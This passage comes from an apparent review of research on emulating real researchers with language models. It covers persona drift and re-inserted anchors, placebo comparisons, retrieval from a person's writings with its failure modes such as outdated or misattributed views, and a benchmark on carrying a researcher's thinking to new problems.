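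| Condition | Median insertions | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, triggered | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

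The percentages in the last column cover only the decline after turn 8, when insertions could begin. Without an anchor, the student had already lost about 8 of the 20 points it would eventually lose by then. Over the whole conversation, specific correction prevented about 61 percent of the decline, full re-insertion on the fixed schedule about 34 percent, and the reminder on that schedule about 20 percent. A builder who wants to prevent the early losses would have to start insertions sooner.

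In the pooled data, full re-insertion slowed the decline more than the reminder did, but the difference was not significant for either version of the persona on its own. With the milder persona, the reminder was not significantly better than no anchor. Leins and colleagues suggest that a brief reminder may be enough to revive a striking character but too vague for a subtle one. If so, a reminder would suit few emulations of researchers, because a researcher's distinctive judgments may show only now and then.

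Inserting persona material only after measuring drift worked no better overall than inserting it on the fixed schedule, and it did not reduce the number of insertions. A trigger can only react after the score has moved, and in these conversations the score soon moved far enough to set it off repeatedly. Measurement helped when it determined the content of the correction. The experiment does not show how much of that advantage came from the content, because the monitor also supplied a second model's reading of the latest messages, and no condition gave specific corrections on a fixed schedule.

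The benefit of re-inserting the full persona was also brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points across four-turn intervals with an insertion and fell by 5.19 across intervals without one. The second figure includes the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. But in a stricter comparison at each checkpoint, re-insertion on this schedule was significantly better than no anchor only at the three checkpoints directly after an insertion. The last checkpoint was one of these, so the schedule's final scores were measured at a high point.

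Inserting the full persona five times, after each checkpoint from the second to the sixth, removed one of the dips in the score. The score at the sixth checkpoint was 4.59 points higher than with three insertions, but the final score was almost the same (13.6 compared with 13.2). Results like these suggest that, whatever the schedule, it is better to insert an emulation's persona text just before a question whose answer matters.

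### Compared with its own beginning

None of these scores measures fidelity to a person, and Leins and colleagues acknowledge that "stability is not validity." The target for each conversation with a trigger was its own first checkpoint, so corrections would push a student who began with the wrong symptoms back toward those symptoms. In the notation used earlier, the experiment concerns C(k), the emulation's agreement with its first answers, and leaves F(k), its agreement with the original, unknown.

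The student was also a type, so there was no real person to ask what they would have told their friend. Nobody knows whether the score should stay level even for a student of this type. The judges rated each group of four turns separately, and a real student who has just described losing their homework may spend the next few minutes on something else. Part of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 could therefore reflect ordinary changes of topic, and an anchor that prevented it would produce a student who displays symptoms in every reply. Human ratings or recordings of real conversations could settle this, but the study had neither.

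Specific correction also had an advantage here that it may not have in other settings. The monitor received the scores on the same 18 items that the team used to measure success, so its feedback to the student model could list exactly which symptoms the judges had missed. The score could therefore rise without the student becoming more convincing in any other way.

The results show that text placed next to a reply can bring back a fading persona, and that precise text does this better than general text. There is no obvious reason why this should fail for an accurate description of a real researcher. To use specific correction, a builder could replace the clinical scale with a list of the researcher's habits, such as asking for a concrete failure case before discussing a solution. Targets based on the researcher's own replies to similar questions could correct the emulation's early mistakes,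 which targets based on its first replies would preserve.

### A real person's own words

No published study seems to have tested periodically re-inserting a real person's writings into the context. Lin and colleagues designed their system for real users, but both tests of its memory anchor used invented characters, and they state that the results do not validate fidelity for real individuals. Wellyanto and colleagues describe IMPersona, a system that draws on one person's message history. In its test, people who know that person judge whether a single chat partner is human, and there is no sign that the system puts the messages back into the context as a conversation goes on.

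Excerpts could work better or worse than a description. From a description, the model might learn that a researcher distrusts benchmarks, whereas from an excerpt it can learn which benchmark the researcher criticised and why. That detail gives the model more to reason from, but it could also bias an answer about a new problem toward the old one. If the excerpts were not in the context before, any improvement could come from new evidence about the person as well as from the reminder.

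A fair test would therefore use excerpts that were in the context from the start. After a hundred rounds of ordinary work, the emulation would answer new questions with and without the excerpts re-inserted. A fresh copy with the same opening material would answer the same questions, and so would the researcher, privately. If re-insertion turned 20 percent of the emulation's answers from wrong to right and 10 percent from right to wrong, its agreement with the researcher would rise by ten percentage points. Detecting that gain four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would take about 230 yes-or-no questions. Few researchers who want an emulation to save time would agree to answer that many.

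## Whether a reminder restores the persona or only the manner

Any text inserted just before a question might change the answer, whatever its topic, because it interrupts a long run of similar messages and gives the model a fresh example of a short, orderly exchange. To measure how much of an anchor's effect comes from its persona content, an experimenter can compare it with a placebo anchor, which lacks that content. *ContextEcho* made this comparison using records of real work, mostly software projects in which people directed a coding agent (a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code).

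### Asking the question on a copy

Asking a working model about itself adds the question and answer to its context, which could change how it behaves afterwards. The team avoided this with the following procedure:

1. Cut the record of a session at a chosen step and copy the context up to that point.
2. Add a probe, a short question unrelated to the task, to the copy. Record the answer and discard the copy.
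3. Ask the same model the same probe after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.
4. Have a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score both answers without knowing which context came first. A score of 3 means fully in keeping with the default assistant, and 0 means drifted.

The intended persona in these sessions was the model's default, so drift here means moving away from the default, whereas an emulation usually drifts toward it.

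One probe asks the model for its favourite programming language. When asked after filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do," which scored 3. When asked nearly 4,800 steps into a real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant," which scored 0.

Let P be the set of probes, and let J_filler(p) and J_session(p) be the average scores for probe p after filler and after the real session. The drift gap at step t is

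Δ(t) = (1/|P|) · Σ [ J_filler(p) − J_session(p) ], summed over all p in P.

The main results use five probes about coding. Late in one session, ten repetitions of each gave these averages for Sonnet 4.5:

| Probe | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Ever debugged a frustrating problem | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Most beautiful kind of code | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
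| Ever tired of helping with bugs | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| What it would redesign about itself | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 2.10 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

Twenty-one of 22 models showed no gap on questions with factual answers, such as "What is seven times eight?" The models mainly lost the habit of denying that they have tastes and experiences.

### An early shift

The team collected 57 sessions from 29 donors. It tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user turns, and 17 of the models had an average gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. A Claude model had produced the transcript, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's work. When the team tested newer models on ten sessions in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

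The shift appeared early, after one step in Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 in Sonnet 4.6. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. The models usually had only about 30,000 characters of context, which would have limited any dilution, but in a check with uncut contexts the gap did not clearly grow either.

Coding agents automatically summarise earlier turns when the context fills up, a process called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 range the team had decided in advance to treat as no difference. Summarising a conversation is therefore not enough to undo this kind of drift. Shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the models about as much as the original session did, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than anything in a particular history.

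The same context also helped three models choose the next tool call in a session. Their choices were closer to the recorded ones after the real session than after an unrelated one of the same length, and most of this benefit came where the task had stayed the same. Clearing the context to remove drift would also remove this benefit, though it was statistically significant for only one model once the team counted malformed calls as failures.

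The measured size of the shift depends on the judge. With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165. Averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and a consensus of two of them gave 0.025, indistinguishable from zero. Automatic format checks give firmer evidence of a shift, at least in some models. In three sessions, the team told four Claude models to output a single command with no introduction. The models broke this rule 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after real work than after filler.

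### Seventy-eight tokens

The anchor is about 78 tokens long and contains two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. The first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. The second asks for one-line commands and gives an example.

Inserting the anchor once raised nearly all the models' scores on the coding probes to close to 3. In the larger set of sessions, scores were still near the ceiling about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. The anchor combines an identity reminder with an example. The reminder alone restored the answers to the probes, but only about 30 percent of commands were in the right format. The example alone raised that figure to about 95 percent, but the answers to the probes remained as drifted as before.

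To make placebos, the team kept the same pattern of messages and replaced the content with unit conversions, headings for notes or numbered lists. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions were:

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

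The anchor raised the score by 1.37 points and the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62, so between a quarter and almost half of the improvement required no persona content. The rest depended on that content, but the content nearly gives the model the answers. For example, a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can mostly repeat that statement when someone asks which code it finds beautiful.

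The anchor's persona content made no detectable difference to whether the model used the requested format. The team asked for four formats that the anchor never mentions, such as a table of comma-separated values. Sonnet 5 got the format right 82.1 percent of the time with no insertion, 90.2 percent with the anchor and 89.4 percent with the unit-conversion placebo. Most failures without an insertion were correct answers wrapped in unwanted formatting marks. The gains from both insertions had mostly faded 100 messages later.

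The team describes the anchor as a generic reset because it raised the scores of models that had barely drifted as well as those that had drifted a lot, and because a placebo repaired format just as well. The team also notes that giving the anchor's instructions twice, before the session and again before the probe, reached the same ceiling. This is weaker evidence for a generic effect, because the repeated instructions had the same persona content. It mainly shows that the anchor's design has no special advantage over plain repetition. The placebo results suggest that any tidy exchange can repair format, but that restoring the assistant's way of talking about itself takes text about the assistant.

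The team also tried to restore the default persona in Qwen 3 32B by adding a vector to the activations at one layer, pushing them toward that persona along the Assistant Axis. Stronger pushes moved the activations back toward their usual range for the Assistant, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of rising. The test covered only one model, one layer and four strengths, and the team did not separately check whether the text stayed fluent. Even so, it shows that an internal measure of persona can recover while the behaviour does not.

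These results concern the default assistant, so a reminder only has to restore something the model learned thoroughly in training. An emulated researcher's persona, however, may exist mostly in the context. The researchers also limit their claim to manner, so the results don't show whether an anchor can restore a person's judgment.

### In character, but further from the target

A second placebo test measured decisions. Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FinPersona-Bench*, had models trade a simulated stock for 200 days under different mandates. In the placebo test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played three traders in a flat market, each with a target share of its money to hold in cash. Each day's prompt ended with the market data alone, with a reminder of the trader's mandate or with a legal notice of the same length. The average distance from the target, in percentage points, was:

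| Trader and cash target | No insertion | Legal notice | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 100% | 90.3 | 95.0 | 73.0 |
| Balanced, 50% | 40.9 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| Aggressive, 20% | 18.8 | 19.1 | 30.0 |

The legal notice made every trader slightly worse. The mandate brought the cautious trader closer to its target but pushed the aggressive one further away, probably because the aggressive mandate included the words "CHASE THE BIG WINS."

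In a related experiment, a text classifier estimated how likely the traders' explanations were to be in character. Daily reminders raised the estimate for the aggressive trader from 49.5 to 93.5 percent, while its portfolio went from 20.2 to 32.9 points away from the cash target assigned to its persona.

These results come from one model with three to five runs per trader. Each trade in the paper's formula depends only on the persona prompt and that day's input, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of a reminder's content than about drift in a long conversation.

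### Another author's description

If an anchor beats a placebo, its content matters, but the same content might work for any persona. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) therefore used a second control. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and other models received these as system prompts before answering 110 either-or questions on subjects such as ethics and foreign aid. A similarity score of 1 meant that a description's reader and its author chose each option equally often on every question.

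Readers averaged 0.892 with a generic prompt, 0.875 with the author's 500-word description, and 0.883 with unrelated prose of the same length. The descriptions changed the readers' answers more than the unrelated prose did, but mostly in directions unrelated to the author. A reader was only 0.006 closer to the author after that author's description than after a third model's. Someone who compared only the size of the changes could easily have concluded that the descriptions conveyed the authors' preferences.

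The readers could adopt preferences from a text. When the researchers gave an author an explicit policy, such as caution and deference to consensus, the description it then wrote raised readers' similarity to it by 0.185. But the authors' ordinary self-descriptions did not specify their choices well enough for readers to reproduce them. Models already resemble one another closely on these questions, so a description of a real person might have more to convey.

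The other person's material also has to cover the same subjects. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a model that categorizes news articles using six articles from a user's history. Most of the apparent benefit of using a person's own history came from its topics. Replacing the history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while replacing it with a similar user's lowered it by 3.6 points. A history assembled from other users' articles to match in category and wording lowered it by only 0.9 points. For users the model had not seen in training, their own history had an advantage of 0.65 points over a similar user's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

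### A test for any anchor

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, turn this kind of comparison into a score for a single record in a user's history. Let Δ_own be the amount by which the record raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. Let Δ₁ to Δ_K be the corresponding amounts for K matched records from other users. The record's specific value is

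ρ = max(0, Δ_own) − (1/K) · Σ max(0, Δₖ), summed over all k.

They match records by task, subject, relevance, length and date, without looking at what the other users did. A history is credited only if it also produces better results than no history. Otherwise, a harmful history could score well just because the controls were worse.

The same logic applies to anchors. Let F again be the emulation's fidelity, measured late in use, with a subscript for the inserted text. An anchor's effect counts as persona-specific only if

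F_own > F_none and F_own > max( F_placebo, F_other ),

where F_other is the result for an anchor of the same form made from another person's material.

Suppose an emulation of a researcher gives the same answer as the researcher on 52 of 100 questions with no anchor, 56 with a placebo, 63 with excerpts from a colleague's papers and 66 with excerpts from the researcher's own. The researcher's excerpts appear to add 14 matching answers, but the colleague's add 11. The difference of three could easily be chance in a sample of that size.

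The colleague should work on the same problems as the researcher, because unrelated writing, such as a novelist's letters, would be too weak a comparison. But colleagues often agree, so the colleague's papers can also improve the emulation, and the comparison may then understate what the researcher's own papers contribute. Questions on which the two are known to disagree make a better test. On those questions, the researcher's excerpts should bring the emulation's answers closer to the researcher's views, while the colleague's should move them further away.

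## Retrieving from the person's writings

A persona prompt can hold only part of what a person has written, so retrieval searches the rest for passages that match each question.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used a typical version to emulate a volunteer who gave them about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all. It works as follows:

1. Split the corpus into passages. The team merged messages that one person sent within two minutes of each other and paired them with replies that came within five minutes.
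2. Embed each passage. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. Embed the question in the same way and compare it with every passage. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, the cosine similarity is (q · p) / (|q| · |p|). It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
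4. Discard passages with a similarity below 0.35, and any that are near-copies of another passage (similarity above 0.92).
5. Insert the five highest-ranking passages that remain into the context, next to the question.
6. Have the language model write the answer.

Suppose the six best passages score 0.71, 0.70, 0.52, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31, and the second nearly duplicates the first. The retriever discards the second and sixth passages and gives the model the other four.

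Wellyanto and colleagues built an impersonator that split its archive into 500-token pieces and retrieved 50 at a time, so old messages made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in each prompt. The team had not tuned the piece size or the number of pieces retrieved. A builder can also replace embeddings with a keyword search such as BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

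Unlike re-inserted persona text, retrieved passages change with the question. Any that are new to the model add evidence about the person as well as serving as a reminder.

Retrieval can also make an emulation more consistent without making it more faithful. If the system searches with the question alone, the same question brings up the same passages each time, which pushes the emulation toward the same answer even if the person no longer agrees with those passages. Many systems search with part of the conversation instead. For example, the simpler of two memory systems tested in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) searched with the last four messages. In a long conversation, those messages may include replies that have already drifted, and the search could then favour passages that match the drift.

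### Strangers and acquaintances

Guo and colleagues asked their volunteer 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news. Five emulations answered the same questions. One was a model fine-tuned on the messages. Two used the unmodified model, one with retrieval and the other with a memory system called A-Mem, which also supplied up to five stored items per question. The last two added either retrieval or A-Mem to the fine-tuned model.

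Judges then ranked the six answers to each question by plausibility. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and background.

The strangers put some of the emulations first more often than the volunteer's real answers, and they significantly preferred the unmodified model with A-Mem to those answers. The acquaintances put the volunteer's answers first most often, significantly ahead of the best emulation (p = 0.006).

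The acquaintances ranked the fine-tuned model with retrieval above fine-tuning alone in 61 percent of comparisons and above retrieval alone in 69 percent. They ranked fine-tuning alone above retrieval alone in 61 percent. The significance tests treat these comparisons as independent, although the same seven people made all of them, so the p-values are probably too low.

The answers about favourite films illustrate the earlier point that fine-tuning captured style and retrieval captured opinions. The fine-tuned model answered that it was into mysteries and science fiction and returned the question. The model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings*, in less individual phrasing. The model with both answered briefly and named *Interstellar*. However, the three answers give different preferences, and naming a specific film is not evidence that the volunteer prefers it.

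Another question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The unmodified model with A-Mem also leaned toward big cities, in polished sentences that acknowledged the appeal of small-town quiet. Its average rank was 3.67, the worst of the five emulations. The fine-tuned model by itself called the question tough, chose neither, and ranked better, at 3.33. The difference is small and comes from one question, but voice may have mattered more than opinion here, as it may have with the imitations of Dennett.

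Shi and colleagues found a similar division. After three-minute chats, people rated how human their partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. For a model fine-tuned on the person's messages, the ratings were:

| Memory system | Topics that need personal knowledge | General topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Seven most similar memories | 3.94 | 2.97 |
| Memories grouped under themes | 4.17 | 3.19 |

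In the last system, a language model summarised past conversations, grouped the summaries into broader themes, and later picked a theme and looked up the memories under it. The team built it because ordinary retrieval often returned disconnected or outdated memories. Both systems seem to have improved personal knowledge and made style slightly worse, but the standard errors were between 0.17 and 0.58, so none of these differences is reliable.

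Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages their best emulation could use. Its answers improved with more messages, up to about the most recent eight years, then levelled off and became slightly worse. The team suggests that older messages contain outdated patterns. They scored the answers only by how many words and phrases they shared with the volunteer's, which is weak evidence of whether the opinions matched.

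None of these studies shows whether retrieval slows drift, because they used single questions or chats of at most ten minutes. Some traits of the default persona can appear even in ten minutes. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, a friend of the imitated man called the other player incompetent and got no reaction. The friend said the real man "would've pushed back." The system had thousands of the man's messages to draw on, but its prompt told it to stay on topic, which may have discouraged an argument.

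### Obscure statements by four experts

The *mimeo* program searches in advance. Given a person's name, it looks for essays, talks, interviews and other public material, and keeps up to 25 sources. A language model extracts ideas and quotations from them, groups the ones that recur, and writes a profile that stays in the context. For Kassis's main experiments, the program profiled four AI researchers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean) in about 2,500 to 3,250 words each.

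To test knowledge, Kassis asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 about statements that appeared in only one of the collected sources. There were 20 such questions, and 19 of them asked for a particular phrase or quotation. Four language models graded the answers. The number of correct answers in the table comes from one of them, and the number of wrong positions covers all four:

| What the agent had | Correct answers out of 20 | Answers that gave a wrong position |
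|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the expert | 8 | 0 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 |
| Profile written from a model's memory | 9 | 3–4 |
| Keyword search of the sources | 17 | 0–1 |
| *mimeo* profile | 20 | 0 |

All four graders gave the *mimeo* profile 20 and keyword search between 15 and 17. None gave more than 10 to any of the three closed-book conditions, in which the agent had no access to the sources.

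The perfect score follows from how Kassis wrote the questions. He based each one on an item that *mimeo* had already extracted from the sources, and used that item as the correct answer. *mimeo* had also written the profile from these items, so the profile was almost certain to contain the answers. The score of 20 therefore doesn't show that *mimeo* selects the right material from a person's work, or that it would do as well on questions from someone who had never seen its extracts.

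Keyword search using only the question roughly doubled the number of correct answers compared with the closed-book conditions. The passages clearly supplied information that the model could not recall by itself, even about famous people. It is unclear whether a compiled profile works better than search. With the profile, the model correctly answered three to five questions that it missed with search, depending on the grader, and it missed none that it got right with search. Even a five-to-none split would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good.

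A smaller experiment used three less famous researchers, Martha White, Zachary Lipton and Linda Griffith. With a *mimeo* profile, the agent answered 17 of 18 questions, compared with 6 or 7 in the closed-book conditions. The questions again came from the extracted material, and the experiment did not include a keyword search for comparison.

### Confident mistakes

The agent with no information about an expert often admitted that it didn't know the answer. Giving it a persona without sources made it more willing to guess. For example, Kaiming He had described the transferability of learned representations as the most important discovery of deep learning, but both source-free personas named residual connections, the invention he is best known for. When asked which kinds of mental work people can delegate to AI, both gave the opposite of Andrej Karpathy's position.

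These mistakes are a good reason to give an emulation sources, but the numbers are small. A difference between zero and three wrong answers out of 20 could easily be chance. Kassis relies on all four graders having seen the same pattern, but they were grading the same answers. Their agreement shows that the grading was reliable, but new questions could still produce a different result.

### Voice and judgment

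Kassis also tested whether judge models could tell which expert an answer was imitating. The judges chose from four names, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On short requests for advice, such as how to choose a PhD topic, they identified the expert in 63 to 92 percent of the *mimeo* persona's answers, depending on the judge. The persona written from memory was at least as easy to identify.

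Kassis then attached about 7,000 characters of background material to the same requests. Identification fell by 20 percentage points for the one-line persona, 18 for the persona from memory and 23 for the *mimeo* persona. The judges also saw the background material, which may account for some of the drop. On software engineering tasks that came with code and data, the judges identified the *mimeo* persona 25 to 31 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. An emulated researcher's voice may therefore become harder to recognize as soon as such work begins, even before the conversation grows long.

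Two further tests were meant to measure judgment. In one, the agent looked for 21 problems that Kassis had planted in four engineering tasks, such as a training script that leaked validation data. It found 94 to 97 percent of them in every condition. In the other, it made 16 decisions to which a principle from an expert's work applied. It scored 94 to 100 percent in every condition, including the one with no information about the expert. These scores were too high for a profile to improve them much, so the tests do not show whether a profile can transfer judgment. A better test would use decisions on which the expert disagrees with the default persona. A separate benchmark of 217 researchers examines new problems more directly.

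Judge models asked which answer "sounds like the expert" also gave inconclusive results. Four judges from different companies compared the same 112 pairs of answers, where each pair had one answer from the *mimeo* persona and one from a persona without sources. They favoured *mimeo* in 37, 41, 47 and 51 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. The first two significantly preferred the personas without sources, and the other two had no clear preference.

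One explanation, which Kassis offers as a hypothesis, is that a judge model compares each answer with its own impression of the expert. An answer that another model wrote from a similar impression would then seem more authentic than one based on a little-known interview. Whatever the cause, someone who used only one of these judges could have concluded that sources make an emulation worse.

### When no passage has the answer

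Even if a researcher has never written about a problem, the search returns whatever text is closest. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems retrieved many entries even for questions unrelated to the stored conversations. Setting a minimum similarity, such as 0.35, removes some of these irrelevant results.

Filtering passages by relevance cannot remove one that is on topic but lacks the necessary fact. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Joren and colleagues in which a model gave wrong answers 10.2 percent of the time with no passages and 66.1 percent of the time with insufficient ones. A related passage can apparently make a model confident enough to answer when it would otherwise decline.

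Strict instructions can cause the opposite problem. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it received. When the passages were true but off-topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly. An emulation with the strict instruction would not attribute invented views to a researcher, but it would also have nothing to offer on a new problem.

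Models still invent a lot when given a milder instruction. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked stories that language models had written about her life against her memoirs, talks and other records. GPT-5.4 wrote 60 of them without access to the records, and the records confirmed none. It then wrote another 60 with relevant excerpts and an instruction to say when it did not know, and the records confirmed 10. Of the other 50, 26 placed an invented scene in a real setting, such as a company where she had worked.

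Language models did the checking, and some of the unconfirmed events may have happened without leaving a record. Still, the invented scenes in real settings suggest that an emulation of a researcher could cite a real paper and then attribute to its author an argument the author never made. A builder could require the emulation to separate what a passage states from what the emulation is extrapolating, so that the user at least knows which parts to doubt.

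### Views the person has abandoned

Similarity search does not account for when a statement was made. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared stored facts with later statements that either repeated or contradicted them. The contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original and the restatements 0.800, so no similarity threshold can reliably distinguish a change of mind from a repetition. A contradiction may change only one number, as in "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds", whereas a restatement may change most of the words.

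In Yadav's tests, a model with ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time when it had to answer. His company's system stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system retires the old one and records when it stopped being valid. This reduced outdated answers to between 0 and 3 percent. Each test had only 20 to 30 cases and used simple facts about software. A researcher's opinions rarely fit into a subject, a relation and a value. For example, a researcher may gradually come to doubt a method, or keep a conclusion but drop the argument for it.

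People's circumstances and views also change without their announcing it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly makes an earlier one obsolete. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. A question about the commute resembles the cycling message much more than the one about the leg, so a search may return only the cycling message. Finding both messages is not enough, because even the best of the models that received the entire history handled only 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the question contained it. A user who begins "since you think interpretability is the priority" may therefore get an answer based on a view that the researcher has given up.

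Systems that update their memories can also fail. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a small model that marked a stored memory as updated but left the old text in place.

Compiled profiles have a similar problem. Kassis warns that a profile can preserve a position the person has abandoned or turn a conditional remark into a rule. *mimeo* ranks ideas partly by how many sources contain them, so a view that someone repeated for ten years could outrank their retraction of it in a single interview. Dating every passage and telling the model to prefer recent ones would help if the person has put the change in writing.

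### Quotations from the wrong source

*mimeo* checks each quotation against its source. It looks for an exact match, then for a passage that is at least 82 percent similar, and removes the quotation if it finds neither. In eight test runs, the check removed 41 of 311 quotations. When Kassis turned it off for three experts, 2 of the 36 quotations in the finished profiles were invented. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, but the program credited one real quotation to the wrong source.

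A search match shows that the words appear in the source, but not who said them. An interview includes the interviewer's words, and a paper may describe an opposing view before rejecting it. If the text is split between the description and the rejection, the search can return the opposing view as though it were the author's. In message archives, most of the text may come from other people. The man whom Wellyanto and colleagues imitated had sent 38.9 percent of the messages in his archive.

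The search can even return text about the wrong person. One of *mimeo*'s profiles, which Kassis left out of the experiments, drew on a page about a newspaper writer who shared the expert's name. A builder can reduce these errors by storing the speaker, date and source with each passage and keeping enough of the surrounding text to show whose view it expresses. Someone who knows the person's work should still check any quotation that a decision depends on.

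### Passages that do not apply

A passage can be genuine, current and on the right topic, and still be the wrong basis for an answer. Suppose a researcher once advised against funding a project because nobody on the team could run the experiments. If the emulation is later asked about a proposal on the same topic from a much stronger team, retrieval would return that advice, and the emulation might repeat the rejection even though the reason for it doesn't apply.

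Hu and colleagues tested a similar failure in assistants that remember their users. They designed some questions to resemble something in the user's history without needing it. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with ordinary retrieval, and between 36.6 and 46.2 with more elaborate memory systems. The retrieved memories were often very similar to the question, so a higher similarity threshold would not have removed them.

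The models also gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the question, after adjusting for length. Shi and colleagues likewise saw emulations insert remembered details into conversations where they didn't fit, especially when the model was small. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the memories before the model used them. This helped only partly, and it often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories.

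Like an assistant that remembers its user, an emulation must decide whether an old statement applies to a new case. For an emulated researcher, that decision is part of the judgment the user wanted. Retrieval can find the researcher's earlier advice and the reason for it, but the model has to work out whether the researcher would still give that advice.

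## Whether a corpus carries the person's thinking to new problems

Suppose a researcher who has spent years on how computers interpret sentences turns to a new subject, such as whether one AI model can teach another. An emulation built from the earlier papers might frame the new problem, weigh possible solutions and rule out weak ones as the researcher would. Or it might apply the old methods whether or not they fit. Its answers could sound like the researcher in either case. The tests of *mimeo* profiles did not show which happens, because nearly every answer scored close to the maximum.

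### Two hundred and seventeen researchers

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to tell these apart. It covers 217 AI researchers and 3,422 papers they wrote as first author. The team took four elements from each paper's introduction: the background, the motivation, the approach (the general idea of the method) and the solution (how the researcher carried it out). Doctoral students extracted these elements by hand for 100 of the researchers, and the main experiments use only those 100.

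The team then grouped each researcher's papers by topic and held out the most recent topic, which was typically about two years newer than the rest. A model received the background of a held-out paper and had to write an approach and a solution. In one condition it received nothing else. In the others it also received papers by a different researcher, the original researcher's papers on earlier topics, the original researcher's other papers on the new topic, or the held-out paper's own motivation and core idea.

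A judge model, GPT-5-nano, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Foundational premise:** whether it frames the problem as the researcher usually does, for example by looking for the cause in noisy data.
- **Strategic preference:** whether it makes the same trade-offs, such as favouring general theory over practical application.
- **Logic mapping:** whether the argument moves from difficulty to method in the researcher's usual way.
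- **Keyword style:** whether it uses the researcher's vocabulary, such as "feature manifold" instead of "embedding space".
- **Taboo avoidance:** whether it stays away from approaches the researcher has criticised.

A score of 3 means that any researcher in the field could have written the proposal. The averages over the five dimensions were:

| What the model had besides the background | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
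|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.09 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 4.18 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.88 | 3.36 | 3.63 | 4.10 |
| Own papers, earlier topics | 3.12 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 4.22 |
| Own papers, new topic | 3.58 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.40 |
| The held-out paper's core idea | 3.71 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.50 |

On the individual dimensions, proposals scored 0.07 to 0.28 points higher when the model received the researcher's own earlier papers than when it received another researcher's. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond to whose history they receive. But the researcher's own papers improved scores by at most 0.05 points on average over no papers. For Llama 3.1, the gap between own and other papers was 0.24 points, and 0.21 of that came from the other researcher's papers lowering the score. The prompt offered the papers as inspiration, so a model that followed the suggestion would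 have shifted its proposal toward irrelevant work. The judge also scored how similar each proposal was to the real paper, and for all four models the researcher's own earlier papers led to slightly lower similarity than no papers.

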